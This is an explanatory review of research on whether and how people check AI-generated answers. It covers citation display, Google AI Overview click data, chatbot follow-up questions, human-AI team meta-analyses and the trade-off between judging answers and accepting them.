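People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, if pointing at a citation counts as checking, and they tended to rate those answers lower. Ding and colleagues expected this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, which implies that low trust leads to checking. But someone may also lose trust after finding a useless link, and the data can't show whether the low trust came before or after the checking. A participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described checking because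 of low trust: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

People shown five citations were more likely to check them than people shown one, though they did not clearly trust the answers more. Of the 101 people shown five citations, 59 checked at least one, compared with 24 of the 96 people shown a single citation. Some of this difference may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to touch one of five citation numbers by accident than a single number.

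Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to participants, even though they felt no need to check the citations. When participants did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot, so their checks would not reveal a mistake in those sources.

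### Why bad citations mattered more in one experiment

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |
| Citations instead of none | +0.091 | +0.394 |
| Bad citations instead of valid ones | −0.021 | −0.268 |
| Bad links in a faulty answer | One | All |
| Finding the fault | Opening the link, if it was broken | Pointing at the number |

Even after allowing for the different scales, bad citations appear to have mattered far more to Ding and colleagues' participants than to Li and Aral's. Ding and colleagues' participants had more chances to notice the problem, because every link was bad and they could spot an unrelated web address without clicking on it. Li and Aral's participants had to open a broken link to find out that it was broken, and they could open a different link and find nothing wrong.

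The few people who found the fault in Li and Aral's experiment could therefore have reacted more strongly than the average suggests. The researchers recorded every click on a page, including those on the rating buttons, but not which links people opened. People shown references made about 0.33 more clicks per answer than people shown none. If all these extra clicks opened links, and each answer had three links, readers would have opened the faulty one in about one answer in nine. An average fall of 0.021 points would then mean a fall of about 0.2 points in those cases.

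Li and Aral looked at whether a faulty link lowered trust in the first answer each person saw, which was the one people spent the most time on. Trust was 0.028 lower when that answer had a faulty link, but the standard error was 0.089, so a fall of 0.2 is still possible.

Visibility explains Ding and colleagues' result less completely. When people checked random citations, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about 0.6 below the average for valid citations. But they checked only about one answer in ten, so this would lower the overall average by about 0.06, far short of the observed 0.268. People who found a random citation also didn't rate later answers lower.

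The remaining difference may be chance. Ding and colleagues compared separate groups of people, 87 who saw random citations and 110 who saw valid ones, so a few harsh raters could have widened the gap. If a third of the variation in ratings came from lasting differences between people, the standard errors would roughly double and the gap would no longer be statistically clear. Li and Aral avoided this problem by comparing each person's ratings of faulty and sound answers.

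The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Li and Aral's experiment is better evidence that people overlook one bad link among several. Neither experiment precisely estimates what happens when every source is bad and readers can see that. Researchers could measure this by varying the number of bad links and showing each page's title beside the answer.

### Wrong answers with invalid sources

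Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, varied whether the answers were correct. They asked 96 crowdworkers to rate answers to ten questions, including where to combine mountain hiking with wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina. The wrong one recommended Penedès in Spain, which does not produce Malbec, and linked to a real page about wine tours there.

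Each question had four possible answers:

- a correct answer with a valid source
- the same correct answer without a source
- a wrong answer with an invalid source
- the same wrong answer without a source

Workers saw one version of the answer to each question and could open the links. They used four-point scales to rate how correct the answer was, how confident they were in its accuracy and how satisfied they were with it. Neither factual errors nor the presence of a source had a detectable effect on confidence or satisfaction.

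The researchers' conclusion that people cannot recognise factual errors in such answers is slightly too strong. The text reports that factual errors had no significant effect on perceived correctness, but the results include a p-value of 0.014 for that effect. The effect also varied by question, so people may have noticed some mistakes and missed others.

The design can't isolate the effect of an invalid source, because invalid sources came only with wrong answers and valid ones only with right answers. The experiment also had only 960 ratings, so it would usually fail to detect a general effect of sources as small as the one Li and Aral found.

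People did give lower ratings for a fault they could see in the text. In a companion experiment, 27 workers rated answers about debated subjects, such as Watergate's effect on Richard Nixon's legacy, and gave lower marks for diversity and balance to answers that covered only one viewpoint. Noticing that an answer is one-sided takes less outside knowledge than noticing that it names the wrong grapes for Penedès.

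People may respond more to sources when they compare two answers side by side. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, had people choose the more trustworthy of two answers, then showed them explanations and checked whether their choices changed. Naming the sources raised trust more than the other explanations did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources on subjective ones. Li and Aral's results don't split as clearly between factual and subjective questions, since references clearly raised trust on police oversight but not on vaccine schedules.

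### Votes between cited answers

People's votes for the answers they prefer provide far more comparisons, though a vote is not a rating of trust. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where people asked their own questions and chose between answers from two unnamed AI systems. The systems could search the web and cite what they found.

The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score s and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at

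1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

They then estimated how features such as length and the number of citations contributed to the difference in scores. People tended to prefer answers that were longer or had more citations.

For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with its claim. The numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations had similar coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27. Between otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in either number, on the researchers' normalised scale, would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

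Miroyan and colleagues suggest that the presence of citations alone may influence people. The nearly equal coefficients fit this idea, but the researchers did not assign citations at random. Systems that read more web pages also tend to cite more, and they may write better answers. The "irrelevant" label also covered loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source, which are harder to spot than a page about another subject. Some voters may also have liked having extra pages to read.

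People seem to penalise citation faults that are visible in the answer. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined human choices between answers in ResearchQA, a collection of research questions. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 10.1 percentage points. Judges also preferred more varied citations but fewer of them, unlike the voters in *Search Arena*. The ResearchQA judges could spot a missing reference without opening a source, but checking whether a source supports a claim usually means reading it.

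## How often people check answers when checking is optional

Most experiments show people the evidence and ask whether they accept the answer. Someone using a search engine or a chatbot gets an answer with a few links, sees the evidence only after opening one, and is not asked to judge the answer. A display that works well in an experiment may therefore do little in everyday use.

Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers without evidence and 40% after reading it. If they open the evidence for one answer in ten, equally often for right and wrong answers, they still accept 58% of wrong answers overall. But people see the link even when they don't open it, and if that made them just over two percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, it would cancel the benefit. An effect that large is plausible because citations raised trust in experiments where few people checked them.

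A low rate of checking isn't necessarily a problem, since many answers aren't worth checking. If one answer in ten is wrong, a person who could pick out the doubtful ones would need to check only those. It therefore matters which answers people check as well as how many.

### Clicks after a Google AI Overview

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. The participants belonged to a survey panel recruited to be as representative as possible, and had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, covering 68,879 different searches.

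The researchers reran each search in April to see whether an AI Overview appeared, and one did for about 18% of searches. They then looked at what each person did after visiting the results page.

| Next action | Page with an Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
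| Searched Google again or went to another site | about 65% | about 69% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.)

If Overviews were as common among visits as among searches, the 1% would amount to roughly 160 clicks in 16,000 visits. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, although readers could ask for more, and only the next page a person visited. Some Overviews that appeared in April may also have been absent or different in March, when the person searched. A click on a source that had disappeared by April would count as a visit to another site.

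The 1% measures only how often people used the evidence that Google had attached, not how often they checked the answer. Some of those who opened an ordinary result or searched again may have been checking, while others may have ignored the Overview.

Searches that show an Overview differ in kind from those that don't, so the gap between 8% and 15% does not show that Overviews halve clicking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier report on the same data, found an Overview for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. People who type the name of a shop usually want to visit its website, while people who type a full question may want only a fact and might not have clicked anything even without an Overview.

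Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that included search length, whether the search began with a question word, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and each person's general tendency to click. The odds of a click were still about half as high with an Overview. For a ten-word question, however, the coefficients imply that the odds were only about a fifth lower, so the gap may be smallest for the searches most like ordinary question answering. The model can't account for everything that makes a question easy to answer without a click, and the researchers don't claim that Overviews caused the difference.

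### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the causal effect of Overviews by hiding them from people chosen at random. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser and had them install an extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 people, the extension removed any Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. In both groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure whether they had.

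| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

These figures cover the searches that produced an Overview or would have, about 42% of all searches. On the rest, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups behaved almost identically. Agarwal and Sen give slightly revised estimates in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, including a 39.8% reduction in clicks due to Overviews.

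Overviews make people open fewer pages, but this isn't quite the same as checking less, because without an Overview people often have to open a page to get an answer. The experiment also counted clicks on cited sources together with clicks on ordinary results, so it can't show how many people followed the citations. It does show that many people who would otherwise have read a source now stop at the summary. Even if they never meant to check anything, they lose a chance to notice that the summary differs from the source.

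The reduction came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. When an Overview appeared lower down, people clicked about equally often whether the extension hid it or not (0.69 and 0.68 clicks per search). This suggests that moving a summary below the results might lead more people to read the sources. But Google chose the positions, so searches with lower Overviews may have differed in other ways.

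The experiment also helps estimate how many clicks Chapekis and colleagues missed. On searches without an Overview, half of Agarwal and Sen's control group opened an outside page, compared with 15% of visits in the Pew data. The studies differ in their participants and what counts as a search, but much of the gap may exist because Chapekis and colleagues identified clicks more strictly. If they missed clicks on cited sources at the same rate, the true figure would be about 3% instead of 1%, which is still very low.

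A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. They opened 0.36 outside pages per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search in the control group, even though one conversation could include several questions. Many people in this group removed or bypassed the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with AI answers.

### Questions and objections in chatbot conversations

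People can also check a chatbot's answer by asking about it. Biswas and Lin studied this in 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies, drawn from a collection of publicly shared chats and a collection of donated ChatGPT chats. In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, and the reply engaged with it.

Biswas and Lin searched the saved answers for set phrases and found appeals to authority in 31.9% of them. A person who checked about 20 of the matches agreed with two-thirds, and correcting for this would reduce the figure to about 21%. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address that a doubtful user could open, so appeals to authority would still be about 16 times as common.

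A language model, Qwen3-30B, sorted the replies into three groups:

- Checking means asking for evidence, reasons or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"
- Challenging means disputing the answer, correcting it or proposing another one.
- Accepting means carrying on without doing either.

Checking and challenging together made up 28.7% of the replies. A human reviewer who could not see the model's labels agreed with 89% of its checking labels, 92% of its challenging labels and 81% of its accepting labels. Errors in the accepting labels matter most because that group was by far the largest. If every reply wrongly labeled as accepting was really checking or challenging, those two groups would make up around 40% of the replies. The real figure is likely to be lower, because some of the mislabeled replies probably had little to do with the answer. Only one person reviewed the labels, and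 nobody measured how many questions and objections the model missed.

The 28.7% is also a share of replies, because Biswas and Lin left out answers that got no reply, including the last answer in many conversations. The figures therefore leave out people who believed an answer and closed the window, as well as people who left to look it up. The records don't include clicks on sources or visits to other websites, so a person who checked an answer elsewhere, found it was right and moved on to the next question would count as accepting it.

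Doubt was concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant replies, the tenth with the most doubt had users questioning or objecting in over 70% of replies. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). After challenging an answer, users challenged again in their next reply 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Most of this difference arose because some conversations contained more challenges throughout, and only a small part depended on the order of the replies.

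People were more likely to question or dispute answers that contained a web address. Relative to accepting, checking was about 1.7 times as likely and challenging about 1.9 times as likely as for answers without one, after adjusting for things such as the topic and length of the answer. The link may be a result of the user's doubts, since a chatbot often gives a link because the user has just asked for one. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that links reassure people.

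None of this shows whether people doubted the right answers. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the chatbots were correct, so a user who "corrects" a chatbot may be mistaken. Asking "Are you sure?" also sends the question back to the system that may have made the mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such follow-ups rarely changed people's answers.

### Experiments that leave checking to the participant

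Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references from nine chatbots. The students read answers to set questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and evaluated their accuracy. The researchers did not mention the references, so using them was optional.

Students' rates of hovering over references and clicking them were below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Students still rated most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, including some with poor references.

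It isn't clear from the paper whether these are percentages of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in the researchers' own tests. If students clicked 12% of those references, they opened about one source per answer, which would be fairly diligent. If they clicked a reference in 12% of answers, they opened sources for only about one answer in eight. Twelve students are also too few for a reliable comparison of nine systems. Hovering was more common than clicking throughout, which suggests that people prefer a quick preview to opening a page.

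Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran a larger experiment that also showed whether people's answers were right. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions. Its answers contained working links, and a button beside each answer opened a Google search for the question. People could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

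Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, 54 for some, and 63 for none. Twenty-eight percent of participants opened no outside pages at all, including other chatbots and AI summaries.

This is much more checking than the Google records suggest, and the setting probably encouraged it. The search button was always in view, and people knew the extension was tracking them. Many others had dropped out when they learned they would have to install it. Those who remained may have been more diligent than usual, or just less worried about privacy.

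People almost never checked answers by opening the chatbot's own links. Participants opened an average of 1.7 ordinary web pages per question, and only 1% of those visits came from the chatbot's links. That is roughly 20 visits to cited pages over 1,194 answers, or about 2 per 100 answers, which is close to the rate for Google's Overviews even though these participants did far more checking. Counting clicks on citations can therefore miss most of the checking that people do. Better citations would also have helped few of these participants, because they looked for evidence elsewhere.

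In the study by Yazan and colleagues, whether people consulted ordinary websites depended much more on the person than on the question. People were no more likely to consult them when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and those who trusted chatbots more consulted them less often. This is discouraging, because selective checking is useful only if people can tell which answers need it. However, the chatbot did not show how uncertain each claim was, and the researchers had edited its right and wrong answers to look alike. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw the uncertainty of each claim were better at choosing which answers to check.

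Visiting more websites also didn't predict more correct answers. One reason is that the researchers chose questions on which web pages disagree. For example, they asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly call it the first. Someone checking the wrong answer, elephants, could easily find a page that confirmed it.

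The analysis may also understate the benefit of checking. Yazan and colleagues adjusted for people's confidence and for how hard people thought the question was for the chatbot, but they asked about both after people had answered. A person who found a page contradicting the chatbot would probably rate the question as harder for it, so adjusting for that rating would remove part of the effect of finding the page. Asking afterward also makes it hard to know whether people searched because they thought a question was difficult or thought it was difficult because of what they found.

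People who visited more AI sources, such as another chatbot or a Google summary, answered more questions correctly, and the researchers recommend this as a way to check answers. But individuals did no better on questions for which they opened more AI sources than they usually did. People who consult several AI systems may just be better at this kind of task, so the result only weakly supports the advice.

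Half the participants saw the same answers rewritten in a warmer tone, with emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. They were free to check the answers and visited outside sources about as often as the other participants, but they agreed more with the wrong answers (p = 0.03).

### What people say about their checking

Survey figures differ widely depending on how the question is asked. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports that 17% of 2,127 American adults consistently check AI answers. In another April 2026 survey, by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% said they checked chatbot answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. About nine in ten said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility. Warren and colleagues found that only 3.9% of American chatbot users said they never checked.

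Someone who checks answers occasionally doesn't fit "consistently", "regularly" or "never", so these results conflict less than they seem to. Clear Spark Digital is a marketing firm and F-Secure sells security products, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either survey.

The Global Investigative Journalism Network reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The figure comes from the *Digital News Report 2026* by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The technology site The Decoder gives a figure of 4%, but that is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, most of whom don't get news from chatbots. About 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so the two figures are roughly consistent.

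Of the people who did click through, 44% said they wanted to verify facts and 43% said they wanted to check the source. They were more likely to give these reasons than people who clicked through from search engines or social media. Low trust may partly explain this, as only a fifth of people in the survey said they trusted chatbot answers, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

The 42% is hard to reconcile with the click records. If "often" means at least half the time, and everyone asks about equally often, these people alone would open a source for at least one in five of the answers that all chatbot news users receive. People opened cited sources after about 1% of visits with a Google Overview, or perhaps 3% after allowing for missed clicks. Some of the gap may be real, because news readers may want the full story and may care more about the source than someone who asks Google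 how long to boil an egg. But with a twentyfold difference, or even a sevenfold one, people are probably also overestimating how often they click.

People's reports of whether they check answers in general may be more accurate than their reports of clicking on sources. Yazan and colleagues asked 199 participants afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Of these, 33 described always checking, 115 described checking in some circumstances, and 51 didn't mention checking, which is fairly close to the 63 who had visited no ordinary websites. Many of the 115 must have checked all six answers, which is reasonable when all six questions are hard. Because these are totals, we can't tell from them whether each person's account was accurate. People may also describe their behaviour more honestly just after a browser extension has recorded it.

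## Pooled analyses and the effect of system accuracy

Many experiments on evidence and highlights had too few participants to detect a small benefit. A meta-analysis combines results from many experiments and can detect an average effect that each one alone would miss. But the average is a poor guide to question answering if the experiments used other tasks or systems with very different error rates.

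### Teams that beat both members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines synergy as a person and an AI system together outperforming both the person alone and the system alone. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues included, people had help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

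Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate effect sizes. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers. These gave 370 effect sizes, because an experiment with several displays or measures could contribute more than one.

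Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the pooled analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. This time a paper did not have to test the AI on its own, and only 54 of the 451 experiments did.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 effect sizes) | +0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
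| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

These figures are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower. AI therefore helped people on average, but the team usually did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

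The two analyses share almost no experiments, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a general pattern. The size of the shortfall is less certain. Leaving out eight outlying experiments changed the 2026 figure from −0.35 to −0.20, and the researchers checked the AI agents on only 30 papers at each stage.

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Human-AI teams outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46) and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may also apply, since most people who disagree with a very accurate system on a given question are wrong.

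### What explanations add to an answer

The most important comparison for displays is between people who see an answer with an explanation and people who see the same answer without one. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine suitable articles. Their studies all used classification tasks, reported average accuracy and showed each display to a separate group. Across 11 comparisons, explanations added 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

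None of the 11 comparisons involved question answering. People predicted incomes and reoffending, or judged toxic comments, dog breeds, the fat content of meals and insulin doses. Two of the comparisons tested confidence scores, which the researchers counted as explanations. That meant they could not include the law-school questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, because everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence. Those questions appear only in the comparison with people working alone, where they supply four of the 33 results.

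*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled much more data for this comparison, with 33 studies from 27 articles and 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is just under one percentage point if scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

Even this small gain may be too high. Haag rated how likely each study's design and reporting were to bias its results, and the better studies found smaller benefits:

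| Risk of bias | Gain from explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| High | 0.28 | below 0.01 |

Haag included only explanations that show the features that influenced a prediction, similar examples, or changes to the input that would have altered the prediction. The first kind includes highlights on influential words, but none includes a source passage that supports an answer. The analysis is therefore good evidence that explaining a classifier's prediction adds little to accuracy, but only weak evidence about whether it helps to show the Wikipedia paragraph behind an answer.

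The analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues are less direct because they compare experiments with explanations to experiments without them. In their 2024 analysis, the shortfall against the better member was about the same with explanations (−0.25) as without (−0.21). It was smaller with confidence scores (−0.12) than without (−0.29), but neither difference was statistically significant. In their 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). They treat that result as exploratory, since the experiments also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems, and they did not correct for testing many such features.

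In 2024 they suggested that researchers give less attention to explanations and confidence scores. That goes too far for question answering, because neither paper gives a separate result for it, although 96 of the 370 effect sizes involved text. The experiment by González and colleagues would not qualify for these analyses because nobody in it answered the questions without the system. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* is closer to the subject. It reviews 18 studies, including several on chatbot answers, but describes their results without pooling them.

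### How system accuracy changes the average

All these analyses pool overall performance, which can hide how a display affects people's decisions. The same change in acceptance can have different effects on accuracy, depending on how often the system is right. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, colouring uncertain words raised acceptance by about six percentage points for right and wrong answers alike. When half the answers are wrong, as in that experiment, this leaves accuracy unchanged. With a system that is right 75% of the time it would add 3 points, and at 95% it would add 5.4. In a meta-analysis, these results would appear as no effect, a modest benefit and a large one, although readers would be equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in each case.

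The best display in the experiment by González and colleagues raises a harder question. With a paragraph of evidence on screen, people accepted about 85.2% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If both rates held whatever the system accuracy, p, the share of correct decisions would be

0.852p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.152p.

Someone who accepted every answer without reading the evidence would be correct with probability p, the system's accuracy. People who use the evidence to decide are correct equally often when p is about 0.83. Above that, they would make more correct decisions by accepting everything.

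When a system is 95% accurate, readers who judge each answer make the correct decision about 84% of the time, compared with 95% if they accept every answer. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong. Readers would reject 35 of those, but also about 141 right answers.

Whether that is a bad trade depends on the stakes. Suppose accepting a right answer gains 1, accepting a wrong one costs L, and rejecting an answer gains nothing. Judging then beats accepting everything when

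L > p/(1 − p) × 0.148/0.70,

where 0.148 is the share of right answers that readers reject and 0.70 is the share of wrong ones. (This is the earlier condition for when checking pays, with the effort of checking left out.) At 95% accuracy, L must exceed about 4, because readers lose about four right answers for each wrong one they avoid. There is an upper limit as well. If a mistake is costly enough, the reader should reject every answer and look elsewhere.

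| System accuracy | Correct when judging | Correct when accepting everything | Values of L for which judging is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.6% | 50% | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| 67% | 80% | 67% | 0.4 to 5.7 |
| 86% | 83% | 86% | 1.3 to 17 |
| 90% | 84% | 90% | 1.9 to 26 |
| 95% | 84% | 95% | 4 to 54 |
| 99% | 85% | 99% | 21 to 281 |

The calculation probably overstates how much the evidence helped readers. They also saw a confidence score, and the researchers had removed correct answers whose evidence did not justify them. If one in ten correct answers had such evidence and readers rejected all of those, accepting every answer would become the better policy at 75% accuracy instead of 83%.

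Error rates in 2026 fall on both sides of these points. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots on voting logistics, in which 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test says it got comparable results on the web.

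If all mistakes counted equally, readers with these acceptance rates would do better to judge the answers from Claude and Copilot and to accept everything from ChatGPT. But someone who accepts a wrong voting deadline may lose their vote, while someone who rejects a correct one loses a few minutes looking it up. With L that high, judging each answer is better than accepting them all, and going straight to the election office's website may be better still.

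The pooled analyses mostly do not account for how serious different errors are. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. They recommend performance measures that account for the seriousness of each kind of mistake.

### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

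The calculation assumes that readers accept the same shares of right and wrong answers however often the system is wrong. People who know that a system is usually right have good reason to be more lenient. The signal detection model shows how much more. The readers' acceptance rates imply a d′ of about 1.57. If they kept that ability and chose whichever threshold gave the most correct decisions, the results would be:

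| System accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 22% | 78% |
| 86% | 97% | 65% | 89% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 86% | 95.3% |

At 95% accuracy, even these ideal readers would accept 86% of errors and gain only 0.3 points over accepting everything. A flexible threshold helps more when errors are more harmful. With L at 4, judging answers and accepting everything both averaged about 0.75 per answer under the fixed rates, while readers who set the best threshold would average about 0.80.

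Research on visual search suggests that people shift in this direction. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people's threshold had moved without a change in their ability to discriminate.

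That shift would be harmless if people reversed it when the stakes were high, but several attempts to make them do so failed. Short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Question-answering systems could similarly give readers occasional practice on answers with known errors, though people looking up a fact are less likely than airport screeners to put up with training.

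Studies of monitoring add another reason for doubt. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people oversee an automated system in a flight simulation while steering and managing fuel. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people became poor at noticing its failures within about 20 minutes, but they noticed failures efficiently when overseeing it was their only task. People in most question-answering experiments only judge answers, whereas someone using a chatbot at work is usually trying to finish something else.

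The experiments make it likely that readers would accept more than 30% of wrong answers from a system that is right 95% of the time. They can't show how many more, because these tasks differ from reading evidence. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a tool in a picture, but even a careful reader can fail to notice that an answer is wrong. To measure the rate for readers, researchers could show several groups the same wrong answers and evidence, and vary only the number of right answers between the wrong ones.

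Knowing where a system tends to fail may help more than general caution. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, descriptions of where an AI tends to go wrong improved people's detection of errors in three different tasks. The fixed rates show why this could be valuable. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time overall, but 99% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 79% on the rest. Out of 1,000 answers, the number of mistakes would depend on which ones the reader judged:

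| Reader's policy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 0 |
| Judge everything | 15 | 141 |
| Judge only the harder fifth | 21 | 23 |

Judging only the harder questions prevents most of the errors that judging everything would, and loses about a sixth as many right answers.
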